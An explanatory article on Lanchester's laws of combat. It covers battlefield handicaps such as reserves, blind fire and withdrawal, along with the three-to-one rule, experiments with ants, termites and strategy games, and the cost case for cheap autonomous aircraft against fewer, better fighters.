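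The factor also equals 1 − (1 − μ)², so the attackers' strength falls by the square of the number of tanks waiting. With 29 of its 30 tanks in the queue, the battalion's strength falls from 900 to 900 − 29², or 59, so the road made it about 15 times weaker.

Even so, 59 is more than the Syrians' 36. If the tanks were equally good and the Israelis had kept coming, they would have destroyed all six Syrian tanks and lost about 18 of their own. The road therefore explains the Syrian success only if the Syrians also had an advantage in quality. The published account does not give Syrian losses, so it cannot be used to estimate the quality ratio.

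By the same formula, a commander gains more from a larger reserve when over half the force can fight at once, and more from extra room at the front when less than half can. Atkinson and colleagues consider a force of 10 tanks. If six can fight at once, the force's strength is 84 times the kill rate. An eleventh tank in reserve raises this to 96, while room for a seventh at the front raises it only to 91. If only three can fight at once, the strength is 51. An extra tank in reserve then raises it to 57, while room for a fourth at the front raises it to 64.

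### Firing at dead targets

A crew may not know whether a tank it has hit can still fight. Atkinson and colleagues model the extreme case, in which the attackers know every defender's starting position but never learn which defenders they have destroyed. They spread their fire over all the positions, so only the fraction B/B₀ goes to live targets. The equations then have the same form as the guerrilla model used to explain air combat, and the condition for parity is

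bB₀² = ½ × aA₀²

The penalty factor is therefore one half.

The attackers can recover much of this loss with a little information about which targets are still alive. If they can direct a tenth of their fire only at live targets, the factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, and if they can direct half of it, to about 0.81. This well-directed fire matters most towards the end, when nearly all the positions contain dead units.

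Decoys and cover make the problem worse. If the attackers have to spread their fire over three possible positions for every real defender, the factor falls from one half to one sixth.

When neither side can tell live units from dead ones, the side with less room at the front benefits. Suppose that one side can use a quarter of its force at once and the other can use half of its own. The first side's penalty factor is 0.58 if both sides aim perfectly and 0.82 if both waste fire on dead units.

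### Withdrawing before the end

Few forces fight until they have nothing left. If side A withdraws when a fraction w of its units remains, and the square law otherwise applies, its fighting strength is multiplied by 1 − w². A force that withdraws with half its units left has three quarters of the strength it would have if it fought to the end, because the remaining half would have contributed only a quarter.

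Atkinson and colleagues combine all three handicaps in one condition, which applies if the attackers use up their reserve before they withdraw:

bB₀² = ½(2μ − μ² − w²) × aA₀²

In the example, the attackers can deploy only a third of their force at a time and withdraw when a quarter of it is left. The table adds the handicaps one by one.

| Attackers' handicaps | Penalty factor | Kill rate needed for parity with equal numbers | Numbers needed for parity with equal quality |
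|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire at dead targets | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Also deploy only a third at a time | 0.28 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Also withdraw with a quarter left | 0.25 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The attackers therefore need about four times the defenders' kill rate or twice their numbers. The last handicap adds little because the attackers have already done most of their damage. If 200 attackers face 100 equally good defenders, about 67 attackers fight at a time. When their reserve runs out, they have lost 133 units and destroyed 89. They withdraw when they have 50 units left and the defenders have only one or two.

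### Why a longer column adds less than the square law suggests

The number of units is still squared in these conditions, so doubling it offsets a fourfold penalty. This holds only if μ stays constant, which means that a force twice as large can also use twice as many units at once. On a mountain road, the same number of units can fight at once however long the column is.

With m fixed, the attackers' strength is a(2mA₀ − m²), which grows linearly with their numbers instead of with the square. A second battalion queuing behind the first at Ein-A-Tinna would have roughly doubled the Israeli strength, from 59 to 119, instead of quadrupling it. In the combined example, if the front has room for only 33 attackers, a third of the defenders' number, the attackers need about 400 units for parity instead of 200. The extra units have to wait behind the fighting line, as Lanchester's swordsmen did.

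The battalion also withdrew with 27 tanks left, long before it had used up its reserve. In such a case, if the attackers aim well, their strength is simply

2 × a × (units that can fight at once) × (losses they will accept)

With one Israeli tank at the front and withdrawal after three losses, the comparison is between 6 times the Israeli kill rate and 36 times the Syrian one, so the Israelis would have needed six times the quality to destroy all six Syrian tanks before withdrawing. Room for a second tank at the front would have reduced this requirement to three times, while accepting a fourth loss would have reduced it only to 4.5 times.

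Withdrawing was not necessarily a mistake, since the commander kept nine tenths of his battalion and could look for another way in. The model covers only whether one side destroys the other, and leaves out the possibility that a force regroups and attacks from a better direction.

### Ambushes in which only one side can aim

Deitchman (1962) devised the guerrilla model in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* with ground ambushes in mind. *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement* (Kisi and Hirose, 1966) describes guerrillas firing at regular troops who are in full view, while the regulars fire blindly into the area where they think the guerrillas are. Only the attackers can aim, so the advantage comes from concealment rather than from defending in itself.

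Concealment can offset a large difference in numbers. Suppose that 10 guerrillas hide among 1,000 possible positions and that both sides would kill at the same rate if they could see each other. The regulars spread their fire over all 1,000 positions, so at the start only one shot in a hundred goes to an occupied position. Combined with the factor of one half, this reduces their fighting strength to 1/200 of its normal value. They need 10 × √200, or about 141 men, for parity.

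If 20 guerrillas hide in the same area, the regulars need 200 men, so the required ratio falls from 14 to one to 10 to one. Extra guerrillas in a fixed area add firepower but also make the regulars' blind fire more effective, so the guerrillas' fighting strength grows only in proportion to their numbers. If each extra guerrilla added another 100 possible positions, the regulars would still need 14 men for each guerrilla, and the guerrillas' strength would grow with the square of their numbers. The exponent therefore depends on whether a larger force hides in the same space or spreads out.

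Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could use such tactics to defeat regulars who had more men and better weapons. The regulars could win by suiting their weapons, tactics and group sizes to each engagement. But he thought it would be extremely difficult to reduce the high ratios of regulars to guerrillas that successful campaigns had needed. His equations give average losses, but an ambush may involve only a few dozen men. Kisi and Hirose therefore made the model probabilistic and derived a formula for each side's chance of winning.

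### A few good units among many targets

MacKay's doubts about the square law when a few very good units face a crowd can be put into numbers. His equations for the opening of such a battle, with a small, superior force B among a much larger force A, are:

dA/dt = −bB × A/A₀

dB/dt = −aB

Side B kills more slowly as side A's numbers fall, while side A kills as if each unit of side B faced only one opponent at a time.

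At the start, side A loses a fraction bB₀/A₀ of its force per unit of time, and side B loses a fraction a. Side B therefore has the advantage if bB₀ is greater than aA₀, which is the condition for winning under the linear law. The equations also have an exact solution. By the time side B has lost half its units, side A's numbers have fallen to

A = A₀ × e^(−½ × bB₀/aA₀)

Suppose that side A has 10,000 units and side B has 100, each 200 times as good. Under the square law, side A has 50 times the fighting strength of side B, while under the linear law, side B has twice the strength of side A. In MacKay's opening phase, side B destroys about 6,300 units while losing 50 of its own. Side B has lost a smaller share of its force, but it still faces about 3,700 units. If the ordinary square law applies from then on, side B loses, because side A still has 27 times its strength.

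With a quality ratio of 1,000, side A still starts with ten times side B's strength under the square law, but side B wins. When side B has reduced side A to 1,000 units, it still has 77 of its own. Even if the square law applies from then on, side B has about six times side A's strength.

The result depends on when the opening phase ends, but MacKay does not specify this or fit the model to a battle. The model also makes the strong assumption that each superior unit faces a constant danger, however many enemies surround it. This may suit a fight in cover or at close quarters, where few of those enemies have a clear shot. If hundreds of units can see and reach the same target, the square law should apply from the start, and side B would lose in both examples.

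### The three-to-one rule

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the three handicaps they describe, together with decoys and cover, are a natural explanation for the rule that attackers need a three-to-one numerical advantage against a prepared position.

Under the square law, a three-to-one rule needs a penalty factor of 1/9, or about 0.11. The combined example has a factor of 0.25, which gives only two to one. It would give three to one if the attackers also had to spread their fire over a little more than two possible positions for each defender. Attackers who did not have to spread their fire this way and who fought to the end would also need three to one if they could deploy only 12 per cent of their force at a time and could not tell dead targets from live ones. Other plausible values give ratios well above or below three. The model therefore explains why attackers may need more units,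 but not why they should need three times as many.

The evidence for the number is weak. Davis notes that soldiers have discussed the rule for centuries but that authoritative sources rarely justify it in detail. He accepts it as an approximation for modern mechanised forces, but only for frontal attacks and only when strength is scored mainly by major equipment such as tanks. He calculates that in mobile warfare an attacker who concentrates well could break even across a whole theatre with about 0.8 times the defender's strength.

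The required ratio also depends on how quickly the defender can react. Davis's figure of about 1.5 to one for a theatre with prepared defences assumes that the attacker can win in a few sectors before help arrives. If the battle lasts long enough for the defender to bring in reserves and troops from other sectors, the break-even ratio rises sharply. Davis thinks breaking even is better understood as an even chance of winning or losing than as a stalemate, because small accidents can push a balanced battle either way.

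*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (December 2025) examines this role of chance. It adds random variation to the square law and calculates the probability that 60 attackers beat 20 defenders. In one case, at a moment when the ordinary equations leave exactly 33 attackers and 11 defenders, the new method gives a wide range of possible numbers, the most likely of which are close to those values.

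The paper uses the three-to-one rule to set the defenders' advantage, so it does not derive the rule independently. Attackers generally do better when this advantage is below a dividing line and worse when it is above. The paper puts the line at 9, the square law's quality ratio, if both sides will accept the same proportion of losses, and at 6.12 if the attackers give up after losing 30 per cent and the defenders after 50 per cent.

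In the calculation, defenders who will accept 50 per cent losses can still be more likely to win than attackers who will accept only 30 per cent, even with a quality ratio below 6.12. The conclusion that the rule depends on relative quality and willingness to take losses is reasonable, but the paper does not compare its probabilities with the results of any real battles.

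## Battles between ants and in computer games

Experimenters can repeat a battle between computer game soldiers, ants or termites and change only the number of fighters, which nobody can do with a historical battle. Fire ants, termites and simulated StarCraft armies all gained less from numbers than the square law predicts. In other experiments with ants and a computer game, obstacles helped small groups of strong fighters.

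### Why ants might not follow the square law

The biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge applied Lanchester's laws to ants in 1993. They used the square law to explain why army ants hunt in huge numbers, with workers smaller than their prey. Other researchers used it to explain why leaf-cutting ants send small workers instead of large soldiers to fight over territory, and why invasive ants tend to be smaller than their non-invasive relatives.

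The pattern also appears over evolutionary time. OIST's *Ant societies rose by trading individual protection for collective power* describes a study in which ants with less armour per worker tended to have larger colonies. One of the researchers, Evan Economo, mentioned Lanchester's laws when discussing this result. But the study suggests that shared nest defence and disease control reduced the need for armour, so the pattern is weak evidence about battles.

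Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, knew of no study that had tested whether the laws correctly predict deaths in animal fights. They expected numbers to matter less in these fights than the square law implies, mainly because animals fight at close quarters. Ants have to meet an enemy before they can bite it, and a larger group has more encounters. A group's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, as they do under unaimed fire, so the exponent on numbers falls below 2.

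Crowding around a target also limits the value of numbers. A second attacker may help a great deal, but a tenth may barely reach the victim. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons model this with a death rate that levels off as the odds against a group rise. In one of their examples, the rate reaches half its maximum at odds of three to one. By their formula, a group outnumbered two to one needs 2.8 times the quality to be evenly matched, and a group outnumbered ten to one needs about 24 times. Under the square law, they would need 4 and 100 times the quality.

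They also point out that a strong animal is usually better at both killing and surviving. Doubling an ant's strength can therefore quadruple its quality ratio without changing the numbers exponent. A biologist who measures quality by strength or body size will then find that numbers matter less than the exponent alone suggests.

### Fire ants and termites

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons proposed a way to measure the exponent. An experimenter takes workers of one size from each of two colonies, makes them fight at several different odds and counts the survivors. With A₀ and B₀ for the starting numbers and A₁ and B₁ for the survivors, the general law gives

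(A₀ᵏ − A₁ᵏ) / (B₀ᵏ − B₁ᵏ) = b/a

The quality ratio on the right should be the same in every battle, so the best estimate of k is the value that keeps the left-hand side most nearly constant across the different odds.

Plowes and Adams (2005), in *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law*, analysed death rates among fire ants that fought at different numerical ratios. The results were close to the linear law and did not fit the square law. A group's fighting strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, and relative numbers had little effect on the exchange ratio.

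The results of termite battles fell between the linear and square laws. In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (2022), Clifton, Lewis and colleagues staged 27 battles in small dishes between workers from six colonies. They painted the termites' abdomens to tell the sides apart and recorded deaths over time. Each pair of colonies fought three battles each at 40 against 10, 25 against 25 and 10 against 40. In control dishes with 50 termites from a single colony, no more than two died in 12 hours, so natural deaths and the paint had little effect.

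The laws predict clearly different losses for the unequal battles. If 40 termites fight 10 equally good ones until one side is dead, the larger side should lose about one termite under the square law, three or four with an exponent of 1.5, and ten under the linear law. Clifton and colleagues found that the larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts.

Their video recordings did not support Lanchester's explanation for this advantage. Instead, each termite killed more effectively when it had nestmates nearby. In Bracken's general equations, this would make a side's losses rise faster than the enemy's numbers, so p would be above 1. For example, p = 1.5 and q = 1 give an exponent of 1.5. Osipov's explanation for human armies, with p = 1 and q = 0.5, gives the same exponent. Researchers therefore cannot tell why numbers help from an exponent measured from deaths.

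Group size can also change the balance between two species when their numbers are equal. *Discovering Native Ant Species*, published in 2024, reports fights between fire ants and native ants with one, five or ten on each side. The native species *Iridomyrmex anceps* did worse as the groups grew. In fights of ten against ten, nearly 75 per cent of the native ants died within 36 hours, compared with 15 per cent of the fire ants. Another native species, *Monomorium chinense*, killed about 65 per cent of the fire ants in fights of five against five and 80 per cent in fights of ten against ten. Lanchester's laws leave the exchange ratio unchanged when both sides grow by the same factor, so these results mean that a quality ratio measured in duels may be wrong for groups.

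Large differences in quality can also hide the effect of numbers. *Toxicity and utilization of chemical weapons* describes fights between 12 *Monomorium* ants and 20 to 120 Argentine ants. Average mortality among the 12 ranged from 2 per cent in one *Monomorium* species to 97 per cent in another, while the number of Argentine ants had no significant effect. The experiment was a poor test of numbers for these two species, though, because extra enemies could not have killed many more ants in the species with 97 per cent mortality, and there may have been little serious fighting in the trials with 2 per cent mortality.

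### Open and cluttered battlefields

Franks and Partridge predicted that numbers would matter most on open ground, and individual strength in complex surroundings. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested this first in a computer game and then with ants.

The game was *Age of Empires II*, in which players can design a battlefield and choose the soldiers for each side. The strong side had Teutonic Knights and the weak side had Two-Handed Swordsmen. *Ant warfare* (2023), an article for general readers, reports that the small army of Knights could defeat up to 50 Swordsmen on a featureless battlefield. When barriers of water split up the ground and channelled the Swordsmen, nine Knights could defeat up to 70.

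If the Knights' army had nine men in both cases, a Knight was worth about 5.6 Swordsmen in the open and 7.8 among the barriers. Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, a trade-press summary of the study, gives a similar figure for a lone Knight, who lost to groups of five or more. This similarity does not show which law applies, because under any exponent one strong fighter can match the same number of weak ones whatever the size of the armies.

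The change between battlefields is more informative. If the square law held exactly in the open, a Knight's quality was about 5.6², or 31, times a Swordsman's. The break-even point of 7.8 Swordsmen per Knight with barriers then implies an exponent of about 1.7, compared with 1 for the linear law and 2 for the square law. Under the linear law, nine Knights could have matched nearly 280 Swordsmen. The barriers moved the battle towards the linear law, but left it much closer to the square law.

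For the ant battles, Lymbery and colleagues used Australian meat ants, about 8 millimetres long, and invasive Argentine ants, about 2 millimetres long. Neither species has specialised soldiers or a sting, and both fight with their jaws. The meat ants won every duel in which fighting broke out. In the group battles, 20 meat ants faced between 5 and 200 Argentine ants. Some battles took place in bare plastic containers, and others in the same kind of container divided into lanes by narrow wooden strips glued to the floor.

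The meat ants killed all their opponents in every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one. Meat ant deaths increased with the number of Argentine ants but were always lower in the containers with strips. A meat ant was therefore worth more than ten Argentine ants even on open ground, so the quality ratio was above 100 if the square law applied there and above 10 if the linear law did.

The fewer meat ant deaths among the strips support the prediction that clutter helps strong fighters, but they do not prove that the exponent fell. The strips could also have reduced deaths by making it harder for each Argentine ant to attack, without changing how deaths depended on numbers. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know how quickly deaths rose as more Argentine ants joined the battle. If 100 Argentine ants killed two of 20 meat ants, for example, 200 would kill four under the linear law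 and about ten under the square law.

An experiment with fire ants suggests that clutter does not always affect how many ants die. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* compared colonies with equal total body mass but workers of different sizes, in open arenas and in tunnels. The type of arena had no significant effect on deaths in the colonies with many small workers.

Lymbery and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why invasive ants do well on disturbed land. Clearing natural debris leaves open ground, where large colonies of small ants can surround their opponents. Putting debris back might help larger native species. But disturbance also harms native ants in other ways, and the laboratory battles do not show how much of the invaders' success comes from open ground.

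### How obstacles produce the linear law

Obstacles do not change the result if they split both armies in the same proportions. They help the stronger fighters when they limit how many weak ones can attack each strong one at once.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let side A have a few strong units and side B many weak ones, and suppose that at most c units of side B can reach each unit of side A. The rest have to wait for a place. As long as enough are waiting to fill every place, the equations are:

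dA/dt = −bcA

dB/dt = −aA

Side A's losses no longer depend on the size of side B, because the extra units cannot attack. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

aA − bcB = constant

This is the linear law with side A's quality ratio divided by c. Each strong unit can match a/(bc) weak ones. For a quality ratio of 36, the results are:

| Weak units that can attack each strong one at once | Weak units that one strong unit can match |
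|---|---|
| 6 or more | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 1 | 36 |

If six or more weak units can attack a strong one at once, the limit on attackers makes no difference when the sides are evenly matched, because there are only six weak units for each strong one, so the square law applies. If only one can attack at a time, the battle is a series of duels. Between these extremes, halving the number that can attack at once doubles the number of weak units that a strong one can match.

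If the quality ratio was 31, the barriers in the *Age of Empires* battles had about the same effect as limiting each Knight to four attackers at once. A large enough crowd can produce the same limit on open ground, because only so many fighters fit around one opponent, but obstacles make the limit apply sooner. The calculation assumes that a waiting fighter fills an empty place immediately. If the fighter has to get around a barrier first, the strong side does better than calculated.

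Real fights between ants change constantly as ants join and leave them. Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, described battles between two *Lasius* species with the methods chemists use for reactions. They ran one set of hour-long experiments to see how ants grouped in combat and another set to measure casualties. With this approach, researchers can directly compare duels with group attacks on isolated ants, instead of inferring the difference from the final number of deaths.

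### Chimpanzees deciding whether to fight

Unlike ants in a laboratory container, which have little choice about fighting, wild chimpanzees can retreat if they hear a rival group. Researchers have used recorded calls to study how numbers affect this decision. Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) found in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* that a model based on the square law could predict when chimpanzees were willing to enter a contest.

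According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, parties approached a recording of one unfamiliar male only when they included at least three adult males. The recordings and mathematical models together suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber their rivals by about 1.5 to 1. Two males outnumber a single caller by 2 to 1, so this threshold alone does not explain why they hold back. They may be allowing for other rivals who have not called.

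When fighters are equally good, a side that outnumbers its enemy by 1.5 to 1 has 2.25 times the enemy's strength under the square law and 1.5 times under the linear law. Either advantage could be enough to make fighting worthwhile, depending on how much the chimpanzees stand to gain and how much injury they can tolerate. The threshold therefore shows that they take numbers into account, but not that deaths would follow the square law. The chimpanzees in the experiments heard a loudspeaker and fought no battle, so there were no deaths to count.

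### Predicting battles in StarCraft

A program that plays StarCraft, a strategy game with many types of soldier and vehicle, has to decide when to attack and when to retreat. It can simulate the coming battle, but this takes time. In *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015) replaced the simulation with a Lanchester equation and let the program learn each unit type's strength from earlier battles.

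A unit's initial strength is its damage per game frame multiplied by its remaining hit points, the amount of damage it can still take. This is the product of attack and toughness from the square law. For a mixed army, the model multiplies the average strength by the number of units raised to the power k. MacKay's measure for mixed forces has the same form but a different exponent.

Two marines with half their health left beat one marine at full health, although a model that adds up the units' strengths predicts a draw because both sides have the same total health. The pair deals damage twice as fast, so it kills the single marine in the time he needs to kill one of them, and the other survives.

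The program improves its estimates of unit strength by comparing the survivors the equation predicts with the actual survivors of each recorded battle. It adjusts the strengths to make the recorded results as likely as possible, with a penalty that keeps them near their initial values when there is little data. Each player has separate strengths for the same type of unit, so a marine under a skilled player can count for more. The learned strength therefore reflects how a player uses a unit as well as the unit's weapons and armour.

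Stanescu and colleagues found that an exponent of about 1.56 worked best as a single value for all battles. With this exponent, an army with twice as many units can match an enemy whose units are about 2.9 times as good. They attribute the advantage of numbers to how fast units can find new targets, not to the range of their weapons. A swordsman usually takes longer than a rifleman to engage a new target because he has to walk to it.

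They tested the model on 500 simulated battles between armies of up to seven unit types. They compared the results with those of an earlier model, from *Predicting Army Combat Outcomes in StarCraft*, that treats ten marines as exactly ten times as strong as one.

| Battles used for training | Lanchester model: winners predicted correctly | Earlier model: winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
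| 10 | 89.8% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 89.4% |
| 500 | 93.2% | 91.2% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the exponent. The Lanchester model starts with good estimates of unit strength, which help most when there are few battles to learn from, and its lead shrinks from 6.8 to 2 percentage points as training increases. The battles also differed, with larger armies and more unit types for the Lanchester model. A model with strength proportional to numbers still predicted more than nine winners in ten, so a high success rate is weak evidence for any particular exponent.

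The simulator also ignores collisions, so units never block each other's way. In the full game, crowding could make numbers less valuable and lower the exponent. Every simulated unit moved towards the closest enemy if none was in range, and otherwise chose which enemy to attack based on that enemy's damage and hit points. Units that spread their fire differently could produce another exponent.

Stanescu and colleagues then used the model in UAlbertaBot, a program that plays full games against other programs. It played 200 games against each of six opponents. Using simulations to decide when to attack, it won 60.8 per cent of its games on average. Using the Lanchester model instead raised this to 63.9 per cent with the initial strengths and 69.7 per cent with strengths learned separately for each opponent. The program built only zealots, which fight hand to hand, and the tournament did not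 compare different exponents. The results therefore show that the model helped the program decide when to attack, but not that 1.56 was the right exponent.

The model did worst against IceBot, which defended itself with bunkers. Soldiers inside a bunker gain protection and extra range, and workers can repair it during the fight. UAlbertaBot could not see how many soldiers were inside and had to estimate the number from the damage to its own units. It won only 23.5 per cent of these games even after training. The equation also leaves out terrain and unit positions, and it cannot represent a medic who heals other soldiers.

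Uriarte and Ontañón's *Automatic Learning of Combat Models for RTS Games* learns combat models from recordings of StarCraft games and compares them with models built by hand. One of the three models in *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) uses the square law. It combines the damage rates of 163 unit types with a rule for which targets each army attacks first, so it can predict which units survive as well as which side wins. The model assumes its exponent of 2, so that value is not independent evidence against 1.56.

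### What carries over to other fighters

Obstacles should have the same effect on any fighters that have to get close to their targets. With guns, the number who can attack at once depends on how many have a clear shot, not how many can stand around the target. A ditch that stops a crowd of swordsmen does little against riflemen on the other side, but a wall or a bend in a road can block their fire, as happened to the Israeli tanks at Ein-A-Tinna. Cover can also hide weak fighters from a strong one, which may help the larger side.

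The exponents themselves are harder to apply elsewhere. The exponent for fire ants was close to 1 because of how they fight, and the StarCraft exponent of 1.56 depends on the mixture of units and the rules they follow. The StarCraft figure is close to Osipov's 1.5 for land battles, but the simulated armies had none of the long fronts, fortifications or unrecorded reserves that affected his data.

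Fighters also differ in their willingness to keep fighting. Worker ants are sterile and can benefit from dying for the colony, and game units fight on if programmed to. Soldiers and chimpanzees may leave long before one side has destroyed the other. An experiment that continues until every fighter on one side is dead can measure how numbers affect killing, but not when a real force would give up.

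## Cheap autonomous aircraft against fewer, better ones

Lanchester's equations ignore what a unit costs, but an air force has to pay for its aircraft, and AI may make large numbers of them much cheaper. In January 2026, Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND considered this possibility in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They used the square law to analyse one of the four competitions, quantity against quality.

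Homeland Security News Wire, which summarised their findings under the same title, reports that they expect quantity to become more important relative to quality in some applications as uncrewed aircraft and other systems become cheaper and more capable. They still expect the most advanced and expensive systems to keep important roles.

### Why the larger force could be the cheaper one

In 1945, the German Me 262 jet fighter had roughly a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a press account of the report. If nine was the quality ratio, then under the square law three Mustangs (√9) would match one jet. Burdette and colleagues suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. A force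 with more than three times the numbers should then be able to beat any such opponent.

In the past, a force that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. Three Mustangs needed three pilots, each with months of training. An autonomous aircraft needs no pilot, ejection seat, life support or cockpit, and an air force can store it for years and test it occasionally, as it would a missile. By one estimate in ScienceBlog, a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American aircraft, would cost 4.7 times less than a J-20, a piloted Chinese stealth fighter.

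The larger force is cheaper if this price ratio is greater than the number of simple aircraft needed to match one superior aircraft. With a quality ratio of 9, the square law requires three simple aircraft. At a price ratio of 4.7 to one, those three cost about 64 per cent as much as the fighter they match.

### The example of 300 against 950

ScienceBlog illustrates the argument with 300 highly capable autonomous fighters and 950 simpler drones. If the quality ratio is 9, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 under the square law, and the drones have 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left. Under the linear law, the strengths are 2,700 and 950, and the fighters win with about 194 left.

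The cheaper swarm wins only narrowly even under the square law, although ScienceBlog writes that it wins "every time". The two sides would be evenly matched at 900 drones, and the swarm has 950. It would lose if the quality ratio were just above 10.

The meaning of "nine to one" matters even more. ScienceBlog describes it in one place as a lethality advantage and in another as killing nine enemy aircraft for each one lost. These are the same only if the two sides have equal numbers or the linear law applies. With a quality ratio of 9 under the square law, the 300 fighters would at first destroy about 2.8 drones for each fighter lost, because they are heavily outnumbered, and about 2.2 per loss over the whole battle. If they destroyed nine drones per loss throughout, they would destroy all 950 and lose only 106 fighters, which is the linear law's result.

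The nine-to-one figure for the Me 262 is ambiguous in the same way. If it was the jet's record in combat, it needs correcting for relative numbers before it can be used in the square law. If the jets shot down nine Mustangs for each jet lost while outnumbered three to one on average, their quality ratio would be 27, and matching them would take 5.2 Mustangs per jet instead of the three that a ratio of nine implies. If the record came from pilots' claims, it could also be too high, as claims were in the Battle of Britain.

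### What the larger force costs under other exponents

The argument also depends on the exponent on numbers. The table shows how many simple aircraft would match 300 superior ones at a quality ratio of 9, and what they would cost at the reported price ratio of 4.7.

| Numbers exponent | Simple aircraft needed for parity | Cost compared with the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 64% |
| 1.5 | about 1,300 | 92% |
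| 1.3 | about 1,630 | 115% |
| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 191% |

The 950 drones win only if the exponent is at least 1.91. But they cost as much as about 202 of the fighters, so their side has spent a third less than its opponent. For the same money, it could buy 1,410 drones, which would win with any exponent above about 1.42. The case for cheap aircraft is therefore stronger on equal budgets than in the example.

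Even an exponent of 1.42 is higher than the historical estimates for air combat, which range from 0.8 to 1.3. At 1.3, the cheaper aircraft would narrowly fail to save money. Future battles may meet the square law's conditions better than the dogfights of 1940 did if aircraft share sensor data and can all fire long-range missiles from the start, but nobody has data from a large battle of this kind.

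Limited ammunition could also favour the larger force, whatever the exponent. In Lanchester's equations, each unit keeps killing for as long as it survives, but a fighter has to fly home when it runs out of missiles. If each of the 300 fighters carries four missiles and half the missiles hit, the fighters can destroy at most 600 of the 950 drones before they have to rearm. That leaves at least 350 drones free to attack whatever the fighters were protecting.

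### How much the price ratio can show

The price ratio of 4.7 compares a piloted aircraft with an unpiloted one. In ScienceBlog's example, however, the 300 superior fighters are autonomous too, so their owner would also save on pilots and cockpits, and the ratio would be lower. If removing the pilot made a superior fighter a third cheaper, the ratio would fall to about 3.1, and 950 drones would cost slightly more than 300 fighters. AI gives the larger force a cost advantage only if it lowers the price of simple aircraft by a greater proportion than that of advanced ones, or if the advanced ones still need crews.

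The price of a simple aircraft also depends heavily on what it has to do. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power research group, put "attritable" aircraft, which are cheap enough for commanders to risk losing, at $2 million to $20 million, depending on their mission systems. ScienceBlog puts an F-35, the main American stealth fighter, at about $80 million. That would buy about four of the most expensive attritable aircraft or 40 of the cheapest.

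If an F-35 were nine times as good as a simple aircraft, the simple one would be better value if it cost less than about $27 million under the square law, but only if it cost less than about $9 million under the linear law. The quality ratio is unlikely to stay the same across that whole price range. A $2 million aircraft may lack the radar or missiles to fight an F-35 at all, and adding them would raise its price.

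Purchase prices also leave out much of the total cost. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that autonomous aircraft could be more affordable than crewed ones, but its figures exclude development and sustainment. A 2023 government estimate put the cost of sustaining the F-35 at $1.58 trillion over the programme's lifetime. If autonomous aircraft can stay in storage until a war begins, they may save more than their purchase prices suggest.

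Cheap aircraft save less money if they survive only a few flights, and may be a poor buy despite their low price. An earlier RAND study found reusable drones much cheaper than expendable ones if a conflict required more than a few sorties. An aircraft that costs five times as much but flies ten times as many sorties costs half as much per sortie.

### Getting the drones into the battle

The 950 drones also have to arrive together. If mechanical failures, jamming or lack of range keep 51 of them away, the other 899 are just below parity and lose under the square law. If all 950 arrive in two equal waves, the fighters destroy both waves and about 200 fighters survive.

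The superior fighters could gain a similar advantage from better sensors. If they detect the drones first and fire from beyond the drones' range, they take no losses during their opening shots. They need to destroy only 51 drones, about one for every six fighters, before the drones can fire back. Against 1,410 drones, they would have to destroy more than 500.

Range matters less if the drones can take off close to the fighting, but the enemy can then attack their bases. Burdette and colleagues recommend exploring cheap air-combat drones that need no runway. The Mitchell Institute expects such drones to help the US Air Force keep flying when missiles threaten its airfields.

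The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran showed how vulnerable advanced aircraft can be on the ground. Scharre's essay *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the war of the future", 2026) describes an Iranian missile attack that destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a $300 million early-warning aircraft, leaving the United States with 15 of them. Iranian missiles also targeted five American tanker aircraft. Over 39 days, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroying or damaging at least eight American aircraft.

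These losses show that a weaker opponent can reduce a small fleet without fighting it in the air. Under the square law, a fleet that loses a tenth of its aircraft on the ground loses 19 per cent of its fighting strength. The losses are weak evidence about the quality ratio in the air, where American forces had control and carried out more than 13,000 strikes.

### Drones alongside crewed fighters

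American planners mostly intend to use drones to supplement crewed fighters. According to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the US Air Force wants thousands of relatively cheap autonomous aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) predicts the same role for drones.

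The Mitchell Institute tested the idea in wargames. *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that large numbers of moderately capable drones forced the Chinese side to use up many missiles. The participants valued the drones as an addition to the crewed aircraft already planned, and thought the drones should also operate independently. The institute belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, which also publishes the magazine. Wargames depend on the assumptions of the people who design and play them, so they are weaker evidence than combat.

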